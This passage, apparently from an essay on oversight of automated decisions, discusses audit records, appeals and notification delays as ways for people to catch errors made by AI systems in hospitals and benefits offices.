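Reviewers' decisions leave a record that other people can study. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where software records radiologists' diagnoses, a senior radiologist audits them and a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance. A sudden rise in refusals could alert the officer to a problem that each radiologist had seen only once or twice.

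A person can also listen to someone who objects to a decision. Cigna paid for Nick van Terheyden's blood test after an independent reviewer read his medical record. But that reviewer did not have to approve the original denial. The benefits office could let the AI decide and give its clerks the full file whenever a family contests a decision. An AI system that acts directly can keep records too.

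Even delay does not require a person, since the office could notify families immediately and wait a few weeks before stopping a payment. A family would usually recognise a case of mistaken identity at once, but many families would not reply. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, according to Worledge and colleagues, so an office that relied on objections alone would probably miss most of its mistakes.
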